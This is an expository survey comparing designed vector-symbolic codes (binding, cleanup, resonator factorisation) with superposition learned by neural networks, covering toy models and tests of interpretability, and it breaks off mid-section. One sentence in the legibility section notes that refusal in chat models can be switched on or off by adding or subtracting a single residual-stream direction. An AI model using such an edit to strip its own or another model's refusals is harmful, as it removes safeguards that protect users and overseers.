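# Designed Distributed Codes and Emergent Superposition: Which Makes a Neural Network Easier to Read?

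## The two kinds of code and what it means to read them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers and computes the next list. Each list is the network's internal state at that point, and each number in it is the value of one neuron. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each list is computed from the one before. Nobody decides what each neuron represents, so there is no record of it to look up afterwards.

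Two fields study how such lists can carry meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the states of trained networks represent. Researchers who work on vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs), also called hyperdimensional computing, decide beforehand which vector stands for which symbol and which operations combine vectors. Both kinds of code spread many items over the same numbers, but they differ in how easily a person can read the items back. "Reading" covers several tasks, and one can be possible without another.

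### A state as a sum of directions

The simplest code gives every item its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and note that it is appealing because the structure of the hardware mirrors the structure of the knowledge, but it wastes neurons. In a distributed representation, each item uses many neurons and each neuron serves many items. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, compare how many items each code can represent. If an item uses M out of D binary neurons, a local code can represent D/M items, while a distributed code can represent as many items as there are ways of choosing M neurons from D. With 100 neurons and 5 per item, that is 20 items for the local code and about 75 million for the distributed one. However,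 a single neuron's value in a distributed code can't be interpreted without knowing the values of the others.

Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaning in directions as well as in neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Its *feature direction* is the vector that goes into the state when the feature is present. If feature *i* has the value *f*ᵢ (zero when it is absent) and the direction *w*ᵢ, then the state *h* is a weighted sum:

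*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

The obvious way to read feature *i* back is to take the dot product of *h* with *w*ᵢ, which measures how far *h* points in that direction.

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, distinguish three senses: a direction that an analysis tool returns, a component that the network's later computation depends on, and a property of the data itself. "Is in French" is a feature in the third sense, whether or not a tool has found a direction for it or the network uses it.

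In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, part of the sum is built in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text, as the input's initial vector plus whatever each layer has added since. This is a sum over layers, and treating it as a sum over features requires an assumption called the *linear representation hypothesis*. The strong version holds that every concept has a direction, and the weak version holds that some do. Superposition needs only the weak version. There is a good deal of evidence against the strong version. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a plane, though this case is contested because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also form a circle.

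### Why so many directions fit

A space of D dimensions holds only D directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. If two vectors each have D entries, set to +1 or −1 by coin toss, their dot product is a sum of D random signs, which averages zero and has a typical size of √D. Dividing by D, the squared length of either vector, gives their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them), which has a typical size of about 1/√D. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which puts the angle within about half a degree of 90. Designers of VSAs rely on this property. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (2025) explains that their vectors typically have 1,000 dimensions or more, and that the angles cluster more tightly around 90 degrees as the dimension grows.

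Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI Safety* that, for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, an *n*-dimensional space contains at least e^(*c*ε²*n*) directions, no two of which overlap by more than ε, where *c* is a constant. So the number of usable directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Directions that are only almost at right angles still overlap, and the overlap causes interference, which is the error that other items in the same vector add to the reading of one item. In Levine's illustration, five features in a plane point at the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are present at full strength, reading the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second has a component of 0.31 along the first's direction.

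Besides blurring values, interference can make different inputs impossible to tell apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, where red, green and blue are represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, then lands on the same point as a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, so no decoder can distinguish them. Allowing at most two of the three colours at once removes the ambiguity, but the code can no longer represent salmon or white. So a code can hold extra features only if the data meet a condition, which the paper gives as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

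### Mixed neurons are not yet superposition

In *emergent superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions learned in training. People often infer it from *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" of neuroscience was mildly polysemantic because it also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

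A neuron that responds to several features, called polysemantic, is weak evidence of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons and two features. Each feature direction starts on one neuron's axis, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation restores the original code. Superposition therefore has to be a claim about feature directions. The definition the paper adopts requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated error.

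Rotation is a realistic possibility in transformers. In the feed-forward blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream like this, so features there may lie in any direction. Chance can also produce mixed neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues review small models with width to spare, in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron and training leaves them there. Superposition does occur in small models that researchers can inspect completely, but Barez and colleagues conclude that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

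### Composition and superposition compete for room

The term "distributed" covers more than one arrangement. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026 version), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls superposition a subtype of distributed representation. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) divides the concept into two strategies, composition and superposition, which he says are in tension. Using examples from Thorpe (1989), he shows how neurons that are either on or off might represent coloured shapes when there are four colours and four shapes.

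Thorpe's local code has sixteen neurons, one per combination. It needs many neurons, but it is flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. By adding up its inputs, a later neuron can also pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles.

His semi-local code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and a green square switches on "green" and "square". Olah calls this composition. A reader who learns the eight meanings can understand all sixteen objects. But the code doesn't record which colour goes with which shape, so a red circle together with a blue square produces the same state as a blue circle together with a red square. Kleyko and colleagues discuss this loss as the "superposition catastrophe", and it is why VSAs have a binding operation, which ties a colour to its shape.

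The highly distributed code uses only four neurons, which have sixteen possible on-off patterns, and assigns each coloured shape its own pattern. Olah calls this maximal superposition. As in the local code, each feature is a whole combination of colour and shape. Most individual colours and shapes cannot be picked out by any weighted sum of the four neurons.

The two strategies compete because a fixed set of neurons has a limited number of states, which can represent either free combinations of a few features or a larger number of items that occur one at a time. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Ten features that may occur in any combination need all of them, and adding an eleventh would require 2,048. If only one item occurs at a time, the same ten neurons can represent 1,024 items, though retrieving them takes a nonlinear step.

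Real data seldom requires either extreme. Most features are absent most of the time, and many exclude each other, so large parts of the space of combinations go unused, leaving room for more features. Thorpe's fourth code, the semi-distributed one, is a small example. Neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square, so colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still be combined with any shape. The counting argument is clearest for on-off neurons. With real-valued neurons, the number of distinguishable states depends on precision and noise, as Shi and colleagues note, so the number of dimensions alone does not set a limit. The trade-off still holds as the sparsity condition, which is that fewer features can share the space when more of them may be present at once.

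### Designed codes overlap too

A designed code also puts far more symbols into a space than the space has dimensions, and it stores several at once by adding them. VSA researchers call this addition bundling or, confusingly, superposition. Bundling is useful because the sum of two random vectors stays highly similar to both, even though the two are nearly unrelated to each other, as *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes. The overlap between a sum and its parts is deliberate, and the interference between unrelated symbols is the same as in a trained network.

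The two kinds of code differ in who holds the codebook, the list of vectors with one entry for each symbol. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), which builds a version of the programming language Lisp out of vectors, includes the codebook in its definition of a VSA. Besides its algebra, the architecture has a memory that stores the known symbols, so that a noisy result can be replaced with the nearest one. In that implementation, the memory is a lookup table. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) describes codebooks of random +1/−1 vectors, generated from fixed seeds, with each vector assigned to a named concept.

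Someone reading a trained network has no such list. Writers on superposition often cite the guarantee from compressed sensing that one can recover a few active features from a state much shorter than the list of possible features. But this guarantee, as Levine points out, assumes that the decoder already has the directions. For a trained network, one must infer the directions and the feature values together from the states alone. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from recovering features with known directions, because several different sets of directions may reproduce the same states equally well.

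The two kinds of code also differ in how they combine items. The designer of a VSA chooses the operation that joins a role to its filler (a colour slot to "red", for example) and therefore also has the operation that undoes it. In a trained network, the layers join items by a method learned during training, and someone with a complete list of directions would still have to discover that method.

A reader can have the directions without knowing what they mean. Mack and colleagues built a language model, the ParityTransformer, in which a formula computes every direction from its index number before training begins. Training then determines what each index represents, so the researchers had to work that out afterwards. They found that positive and negative values on the same index mostly stood for unrelated concepts, so they counted each direction as two features. Interpreting directions is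 also error-prone. The usual method is to collect the inputs on which a direction is most active and look for what they share. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent-looking patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

### Four tests of legibility

Levine calls an AI system *legible* to the extent that researchers can understand how it represents concepts internally. This definition describes the aim but gives no way to compare two codes. Four narrower tests allow that comparison: whether someone can list the symbols in a state, whether the list is complete, whether the network uses the listed symbols, and whether someone can change one symbol without disturbing the others.

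Listing what a state contains requires a codebook and the meanings of its entries. In a designed code with named symbols, a reader can make the list by comparing the state with each entry. This works until the state holds too many items to distinguish from the noise. In a trained network, every list depends on estimated directions and guessed labels.

Completeness is harder to establish, because reading a list doesn't reveal what it leaves out. One practical check is to replace the state with the sum of the listed items and see whether the network behaves as before. Completeness is guaranteed if the designer specifies the whole state, but not if any part of it is learned. Barez and colleagues describe a cautionary case in concept bottleneck models, networks that must base their decisions on concepts people named in advance. These models lose accuracy when the concepts leave out something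 relevant. Later variants recovered the accuracy by widening the bottleneck, but this also let through information that nobody can interpret.

A plausible list of features most easily fails the test of whether the network uses them. Thorpe's local code has no neuron or feature for red, only for red circles, red squares and so on. Olah observes that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's states, would still detect red by adding up the red combinations. Shi and colleagues report a stronger result from Hänni and colleagues, that in suitable networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, a linear readout can approximately recover whether both inputs in any pair are on. To show that a network relies on a direction, one has to intervene, for instance by overwriting that part of the state with its value from a different input and checking whether the output changes.

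Whether a feature can be edited separately depends first on how much its direction overlaps with those of other features. Removing feature *i* at full strength shifts the reading of feature *j* by the overlap between their directions. In Levine's pentagon, deleting one feature moves the readings of its two neighbours by 0.31 and those of the two opposite features by 0.81. Among random vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the typical shift is 0.01. Even when overlaps are small, an edit may miss part of an item because the item may be stored in more than one place. In several chat models, a single direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and researchers can switch refusal on or off by adding or subtracting that direction. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one such direction does not rule out other structures that also carry refusal, and an edit along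 the first would leave those in place.

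## How a designed code is written and read back

A designed code begins with the list of symbols that someone reading a trained network has to do without. To store three-digit numbers, a designer needs thirteen vectors: ten for the digits 0 to 9, and three for the places a digit can occupy (hundreds, tens and ones). The places are *roles* and the digits are *fillers*. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, write the number 842 as a single vector:

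**x** = **hundreds** ∗ **8** + **tens** ∗ **4** + **ones** ∗ **2**

Bold type marks a vector, ∗ means binding, and + means bundling. Dhanraj and Eliasmith attach such vectors to a language model, but the code itself needs no neural network, and arithmetic is enough to recover the 4.

### Drawing the codebook

Designers usually choose the symbol vectors at random. *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (Frady, Kent and colleagues, 2020) uses the multiply-add-permute code throughout, in which every vector entry is +1 or −1. Long random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so the designer can add a fourteenth symbol later without adjusting the first thirteen.

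Random vectors also don't reflect similarities between symbols. Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, argue that learning algorithms can generalise only if similar things have similar vectors, and a random vector for "smart" is no closer to "intelligent" than to "elephant". Designers can instead build relations into the vectors. Dhanraj and Eliasmith make the vector for 3 by binding the vector for 1 to itself, as **1** ∗ **1** ∗ **1**, so that binding **3** to **2** gives **5**.

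### Binding a role to a filler

Addition alone can't store a number, because 842 and 248 would both become **8** + **4** + **2**. Binding has to distinguish them. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) lists three properties that Tony Plate, who developed one of the main codes, required of binding. The bound vector should be unlike either of its parts, similar parts should give similar bound vectors, and an inverse operation, *unbinding*, should recover one part from the bound vector and the other part.

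The oldest method is Smolensky's *tensor product representation* (TPR). It multiplies every entry of the role **r** by every entry of the filler **f** and keeps all the products in a grid:

(**r** ⊗ **f**)ᵢⱼ = *r*ᵢ *f*ⱼ

Unbinding recovers the filler exactly by multiplying each row *i* of the grid by *r*ᵢ, adding up the rows and dividing by the squared length of **r**. If the grid is a sum of several pairs, the answer is still exact as long as the role vectors are at right angles to one another.

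The tensor product of two vectors with 1,000 entries each is a grid of a million numbers, and binding that grid to another role of the same length produces a billion. This growth needn't matter for a small vocabulary. With three perpendicular role vectors of three entries each and ten perpendicular digit vectors of ten entries each, 842 fits in a grid of 30 numbers. But every further level of structure multiplies the size again, and most other designed codes exist to avoid this. Schlegel and colleagues cite Ross Gayler's description of those codes, that they compute the tensor product and then compress it to the length of one input.

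*Holographic reduced representations* (HRRs), Plate's code, squeeze the grid by adding up its diagonals. The operation is *circular convolution*. Numbering the entries from 0 to D − 1,

(**r** ⊛ **f**)ⱼ = Σₖ *r*ₖ *f*₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎

where the index *j* − *k* wraps around, so that −1 means the last entry. With three entries, the first entry of the result is *r*₀*f*₀ + *r*₁*f*₂ + *r*₂*f*₁. Each of the nine products in the grid goes into exactly one of the three sums.

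Adding the products together loses information, so unbinding is approximate. The approximate inverse of **r** has the same entries in reverse order, except that the first stays in place:

**r**† = (*r*₀, *r*₍D₋₁₎, *r*₍D₋₂₎, …, *r*₁)

and **r**† ⊛ (**r** ⊛ **f**) ≈ **f**. The error comes from **r**† ⊛ **r**. Its first entry is the squared length of **r**, which is about 1, and its other entries are random numbers of around 1/√D. If those others were zero, **f** would return unharmed. There are D − 1 of them, and together they add noise about as long as **f** itself, so the recovered vector has a cosine of only about 0.7 with the right filler. That is still easy to recognise, because its cosine with a wrong filler is close to zero.

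Almost every role vector has an exact inverse, but Schlegel and colleagues report that HRRs use the approximate one, **r**†, because it is more stable when the input is noisy. The designer can also remove the approximation error by choosing a suitable role vector. A Fourier transform splits a vector into waves, and if the role's waves all have strength 1, **r**† is its exact inverse. Dhanraj and Eliasmith apply this condition to the vectors they use to build their digits.

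The multiply-add-permute code has the simplest rule. It multiplies matching entries, which amounts to keeping the main diagonal of the grid and discarding the rest:

(**r** ⊙ **f**)ᵢ = *r*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

If the role is (1, −1, 1, 1) and the filler is (−1, −1, 1, −1), the pair is (−1, 1, 1, −1). Multiplying the pair by the role again gives (−1, −1, 1, −1), which is the filler. This works because each entry of the role is +1 or −1, and both square to 1. So every vector is its own inverse, and binding and unbinding are the same operation.

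### Adding the pairs and asking for the tens digit

A sum of long random vectors stays similar to each vector in it, so a dot product with the sum can show whether a given vector was included. Gallant and Okaywe give an example with the sum of six random ±1 vectors, each with 1,000 entries. If **v** is one of the six, its dot product with the sum is 1,000 (from **v** itself) plus noise that averages zero. If **v** is another random vector of this kind, the dot product is only noise, typically about 77 in size.

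Reading words back correctly depends on how many entries each vector has. In a small example with ten entries per word, Gallant and Okaywe add the vectors for "smart" and "girl". Both words score 12 against the sum, while "saw", which was not added, scores −8.

Now take 842 in the multiply-add-permute code with 1,000 entries. To ask for the tens digit, multiply the whole state by **tens**:

**tens** ⊙ **x** = **4** + (**tens** ⊙ **hundreds** ⊙ **8**) + (**tens** ⊙ **ones** ⊙ **2**)

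The two copies of **tens** in the middle pair cancel, leaving **4**, which is the signal. The bracketed terms are interference. Each is a product of three unrelated vectors, so it resembles no vector in the codebook.

The last step is *cleanup*, which compares the noisy result with all ten digit vectors and returns the closest. The signal contributes 1,000 to the dot product with **4**, and the two interference terms typically change it by 45. For each of the other nine digits, the expected score is zero and the typical error is 55. The correct digit's score is therefore about eighteen times the typical error for the others. Cleanup returns the stored vector for 4 instead of the noisy copy, so the interference doesn't carry over into later steps.

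We can also find which place holds a 4 by unbinding the same state with **4** and comparing the result with the three roles. For 844, the result would be **tens** + **ones** plus interference, so both roles would score highly.

Some codes convert the sum back into the original kind of vector, with entries of −1 and 1. Every entry of **x** is −3, −1, 1 or 3, so keeping only its sign records the majority vote among the three pairs but loses the margin. The score of the right digit then halves to about 500, against typical noise of about 32 for the others, so the query still succeeds easily. Angioli, Kymn and colleagues advise delaying this kind of rounding until all the vectors have been added, because each rounding loses information (*Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations*, 2025).

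Structures can nest because a whole sum can serve as a filler. Dhanraj and Eliasmith encode the question "What is 842 mod 910?" by binding the sum for 842 to a role **n₁** (first number), binding the sum for 910 to a role **n₂**, and adding a third pair for the type of problem. The state has seven terms when multiplied out, but its vector is no longer than before. To get the hundreds digit of the second number, one unbinds with **n₂** and then with **hundreds**. One of the seven terms becomes **9**, and the other six are interference.

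Nesting exposes a weakness of self-inverse binding. Frady and colleagues store a tree by binding each leaf to the turns that lead to it from the root. If three left turns were written as **left** ⊙ **left** ⊙ **left**, two of them would cancel and the leaf would seem to be one turn from the root. Left-then-right would also be the same as right-then-left. To prevent this, they shuffle the entries of each turn's vector once for each turn before it, using a fixed permutation ρ, which is the "permute" in the code's name. Three left turns become **left** ⊙ ρ(**left**) ⊙ ρ(ρ(**left**)), a product of three unrelated vectors.

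### The main families compared

Schlegel and colleagues compare eleven designed codes. The table lists the best known of these, the TPR they descend from, and the modular code that Angioli and colleagues study. "Exact" refers to unbinding one pair of codebook vectors, but every fixed-length code in the table has interference once a state holds several pairs.

| Code | Vector entries | Binding | Unbinding | Size when structures nest |
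|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product (TPR) | Real numbers | Outer product | Exact | Multiplies at each level |
| Holographic reduced (HRR) | Real numbers, random with variance 1/D | Circular convolution | Approximate | Constant |
| Fourier HRR | Complex numbers of length 1 | Add the angles | Exact (subtract the angles) | Constant |
| Multiply-add-permute, bipolar | +1 or −1 | Elementwise product | Exact, self-inverse | Constant |
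| Binary spatter code | 0 or 1 | Exclusive-or | Exact, self-inverse | Constant |
| Modular composite | Whole numbers from 0 to *r* − 1 | Add, wrapping around at *r* | Exact (subtract) | Constant |
| Vector-derived binding | Real numbers | Multiply by a matrix made from the other vector | Approximate | Constant |
| Matrix binding (MBAT) | Real numbers | Multiply by a matrix that preserves lengths and angles | Exact | Constant |
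| Sparse, segment shifting | Mostly 0, a few 1s | Shift each segment by an amount read from the other vector | Exact | Constant |
| Sparse, context-dependent thinning | Mostly 0, a few 1s | Merge the 1s, then delete some | None; compare with every symbol | Constant |

Several of these methods are closely related. Circular convolution becomes elementwise multiplication after a Fourier transform, and the Fourier HRR works with the transformed vectors from the start. With its angles limited to two values, it becomes the binary spatter code, which is also the modular code with *r* = 2. Their running times differ more. For vectors of length D, elementwise binding takes on the order of D steps, circular convolution D log D, and the matrix methods D².

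Self-inverse binding makes some queries very short. In an example of Pentti Kanerva's that Schlegel and colleagues work through, one vector holds the name, currency and capital of the United States, and another holds those of Mexico. Binding the two records gives a vector that maps each item in one record to its counterpart in the other. Multiplying this vector by **dollar** gives **peso** plus noise. The query can leave out the role "currency" because binding the records cancelled it. This doesn't work with HRRs, where one must first find the dollar's role in the American record and then look up that role in the Mexican one.

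### When every factor is unknown

All the queries so far start from something known, such as the role **tens**. *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) separates this easy case, where all but one of a product's factors are known, from the case where none are. When no factors are known, there is nothing to unbind with, and the factors can't be tested one at a time because the product doesn't resemble any of them.

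Designers could avoid the problem by always using role-filler sums, but such sums have trouble with several objects at once. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FactorHD*, describe the choice. If a brown dog is **animal** ⊙ **dog** + **colour** ⊙ **brown**, then adding a white cat in the same way brings back the superposition catastrophe. Writing the scene as **dog** ⊙ **brown** + **cat** ⊙ **white** keeps the objects apart, but a reader must then factor each product. (A separate role for each object, like **n₁** and **n₂** above, also works if the objects come in a known order.)

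A product of F factors with M candidates each has Mᶠ possible factorisations, or 100 million for four factors with 100 candidates each. Storing all 100 million products in advance for comparison would take about 125 gigabytes with vectors of 10,000 entries, according to Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019) in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*.

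A *resonator network*, which Frady and colleagues introduced, tests many combinations at the same time. Suppose **s** is a product of one vector from each of three codebooks, X, Y and Z. The network keeps a running guess for each factor, and each guess starts as the sum of all the candidates in its codebook. It then revises the guess for the first factor by the rule

**x̂** ← sign( X Xᵀ ( **s** ⊙ **ŷ** ⊙ **ẑ** ) )

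Multiplying **s** by the guesses **ŷ** and **ẑ** unbinds them and leaves a noisy estimate of the first factor. Multiplying by Xᵀ scores this estimate against each candidate in the codebook, multiplying by X adds up the candidates weighted by their scores, and "sign" turns each entry back into +1 or −1. The network revises the other two guesses in the same way and repeats the cycle. With 100 candidates per factor, the first product **ŷ** ⊙ **ẑ** is a sum of 10,000 combinations, so it is very noisy, but a slight improvement in any guess reduces the noise in the others. Frady and colleagues found that the guesses fluctuated for a while and then settled at almost the same time.

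The network is not guaranteed to settle. In simulations with three factors and 400 entries, Kent and colleagues found three kinds of behaviour. With few enough combinations, the network nearly always reached the right answer. With more, it increasingly failed to settle, but whenever it did settle, the answer was correct. With still more, it settled on wrong answers.

Kent and colleagues defined the resonator network's operational capacity as the largest number of combinations it can search while getting 99% of the factors right, using at most one step per thousand combinations. This capacity grew with the square of the vector length, so a search a hundred times larger needs vectors roughly ten times as long. It was also about a hundred times the capacity of the six optimisation methods they tried for comparison, which always settle, but often on the wrong factors. On problems with three codebooks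 of 40 and vectors of 1,500 entries, the comparison methods they timed found the answer about 70% of the time, while the resonator network always found it. They also tried many changes that would force the network to settle, and all of them made it worse at factoring.

An answer is easy to check by multiplying the proposed factors together and comparing the product with **s**. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) uses this check in its search. If the factors have not settled after 50 rounds, or if their product is too different from **s**, the program replaces some of the guesses with random vectors and starts again.

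### Sums of products, and newer methods

Real states often contain several products added together. Frady and colleagues tested this case on pictures of up to three coloured handwritten digits, each encoded as colour ⊙ digit ⊙ vertical position ⊙ horizontal position. Just 23 symbol vectors, each with 500 entries, can describe 630 possible objects and about 250 million scenes. A neural network trained on 100,000 pictures produced the scene vector, and a resonator network factored it one object at a time, subtracting each object's product from the scene before factoring the remainder. The resonator network could often find the right factors even when the scene vector was somewhat inaccurate.

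This subtraction, known as explaining away, goes wrong after the first mistake, because subtracting an object that was never there adds noise. Hersche, Opala and colleagues measured the effect in *Decoding Superpositions of Bound Symbols Represented by Distributed Representations*, using two factors, 110 candidates for each and only 256 entries. When more than 99% of pairs had to be correct, standard explaining away could decode only one pair, so it could not decode a sum. Running it for twice as many rounds as there were pairs, and keeping the most confident answers, raised the limit to five. Trying several randomly altered copies of the state in each round, and subtracting only the best result, raised it to eight.

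Hersche and colleagues used an improved resonator network in all of these tests. It adds random noise to the candidates' scores, which helps it escape from loops, and sets low scores to zero. They credit these changes with raising the capacity by five orders of magnitude. Three factors with 256 candidates each give 16.8 million combinations. The original resonator network fails on this problem with vectors of 256 entries, but Zhou and colleagues cite an accuracy of 99.71% for the improved network, after an average of 3,312 rounds.

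*Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the resonator's update with a method from image generators. Each guess starts noisy and gradually moves towards the vectors in its codebook, while the method also pulls the product of the guesses towards **s**. With 1,000 entries and 100 rounds, the method's better variants handled about twice as many combinations as the original resonator network, and one variant handled 5.38 times as many when there were five factors.

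Sums remain hard for this method too. Yeung and colleagues imitated the other products in a sum by adding noise of the same strength, in a test with three factors and about 10,000 combinations. The resonator network got 99.5% of factors right at the noise level of two products, 79.5% at four and 25.6% at eight. The best diffusion variant at each level got 99.5%, 88.5% and 51.0%.

FactorHD, the method of Zhou and colleagues, gets much further by changing what the designer writes down. Before multiplying, it adds a fixed label to each factor, so that a state with three factors is

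**s** = (**L₁** + **a₁**) ⊙ (**L₂** + **a₂**) ⊙ (**L₃** + **a₃**)

To read **a₁**, one multiplies the state by the labels **L₂** and **L₃**. The result has eight terms: **a₁**, the label **L₁**, and six products that act as noise. A single comparison with the first codebook then finds **a₁**. The work grows with M, the number of candidates per factor, rather than with Mᶠ. In the tests of Zhou and colleagues, the original resonator network failed at a million combinations, and the improved one fell below 99% accuracy at 10¹². FactorHD stayed above 99%, and at a billion combinations it was 5,667 times as fast as existing methods. But it can't factor a plain product that someone else has written, because it relies on labels already in the state, which act as one more set of known roles.

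### What the reader has to know beforehand

A vector of 1,000 signs can be split into two factors in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, because any vector of signs can be the first factor, and it determines the second. Only the codebook determines which split is correct. A resonator network therefore needs every codebook before it starts, and *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) notes that larger codebooks mean a larger search.

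Reading the digits back requires the three role vectors as well as the ten digit vectors. Someone who has only the digit vectors will find that each one scores near zero when compared with the state for 842, because binding hides the fillers.

Third, the reader must know the nesting scheme, meaning which roles apply at which level. In the vector for "What is 842 mod 910?", unbinding with **hundreds** alone gives **n₁** ∗ **8** + **n₂** ∗ **9** plus interference, which matches no digit. Searching for a leaf's position in a tree also requires a maximum depth. Frady and colleagues set it at five turns and padded shorter paths with a vector of all ones, which leaves the product unchanged. Hersche and colleagues point out that most methods for decoding sums also assume the reader knows how many items the sum contains.

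A mistake in writing or reading the code may not cause an obvious failure. Cleanup returns the nearest vector in the codebook however far away it is, so a query with the wrong role still returns a digit. The usual protection is to reject any match whose similarity is below a set minimum. Dhanraj and Eliasmith apply such a threshold to the problem type. If the recovered vector is not close enough to any type used in training, their system lets the language model continue unaided.

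## How training packs features together, and how they are recovered

A trained network also has a fixed set of directions, but nobody chooses or records them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how training determines these directions, using networks small enough to inspect completely and artificial data whose features they knew.

### The toy model

The input is a list of *n* numbers, each of which is one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the *n* numbers into a smaller number *m* and then restore them:

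*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction of feature *i*, and multiplying by *W*ᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with every direction. The bias *b* then shifts each result by a constant, and the ReLU function turns negative results into zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* counts.

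Without the ReLU, the best such network gives the *m* most important features directions at right angles and drops the others, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it still does this when most features are usually present. But in networks with 20 features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that when features were sparser, the network represented more than five of them, each with its own direction. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

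Two features in one dimension show why this helps. If their directions are +1 and −1, the state is *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). Shi and colleagues calculate the error when each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability *p*. Both readings are right unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both seem absent. That happens with probability *p*² and causes two errors, so the expected loss is 2*p*². Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as absent gives an expected loss of *p*. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss whenever *p* is below one half, and one-fiftieth of the loss when *p* is 0.01.

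### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features are each present 5% of the time and the network has two dimensions, training arranges their directions in the regular pentagon described in the first section. If every direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two opposite features. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the two false readings of 0.31.

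Elhage and colleagues found that the trained network reduces these false readings with a slight negative bias and lengthens the directions to compensate. A bias of −0.45 and directions of length 1.20 (squared length 1.45) would remove them entirely:

- feature 1: 1.45 × 1 − 0.45 = 1
- each neighbour: 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0
- each opposite feature: 1.45 × (−0.81) − 0.45 = −1.62, which the ReLU turns into 0

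The drawback is that a feature at half strength now reads as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The pentagon can also fail badly when two features are present. Feature 2 lies between features 1 and 3, and the directions of those two add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2 and is 0.62 times as long. No readout can distinguish this state from one that contains only feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. This does little harm overall because only about 2% of inputs contain more than one feature.

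Elhage and colleagues also measure what share of a dimension each feature gets:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*w*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*ŵ*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

Here *ŵ*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, each feature's share is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or two fifths, so the five shares add up to the two dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at fractions such as one half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles and three quarters for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that shapes this neat are partly a quirk of the toy model.

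The regular shapes also depend on the features being alike. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more frequent, the directions of the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

### Related features end up together

Learned directions depend heavily on which features occur together, unlike the vectors of a random codebook. In the toy models, features that tend to occur together get directions at right angles if there is room. If there isn't, they get directions close to each other, and if space is tighter still, they merge into one. Features that never occur together tend to get opposing directions, since they would cancel only if both were present.

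Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the experiment with features from real text. Each input was a passage from Wikipedia, reduced to a list recording which of 10,000 common words it contained. The network's reading of word *i* is

ReLU( ‖*w*ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ )

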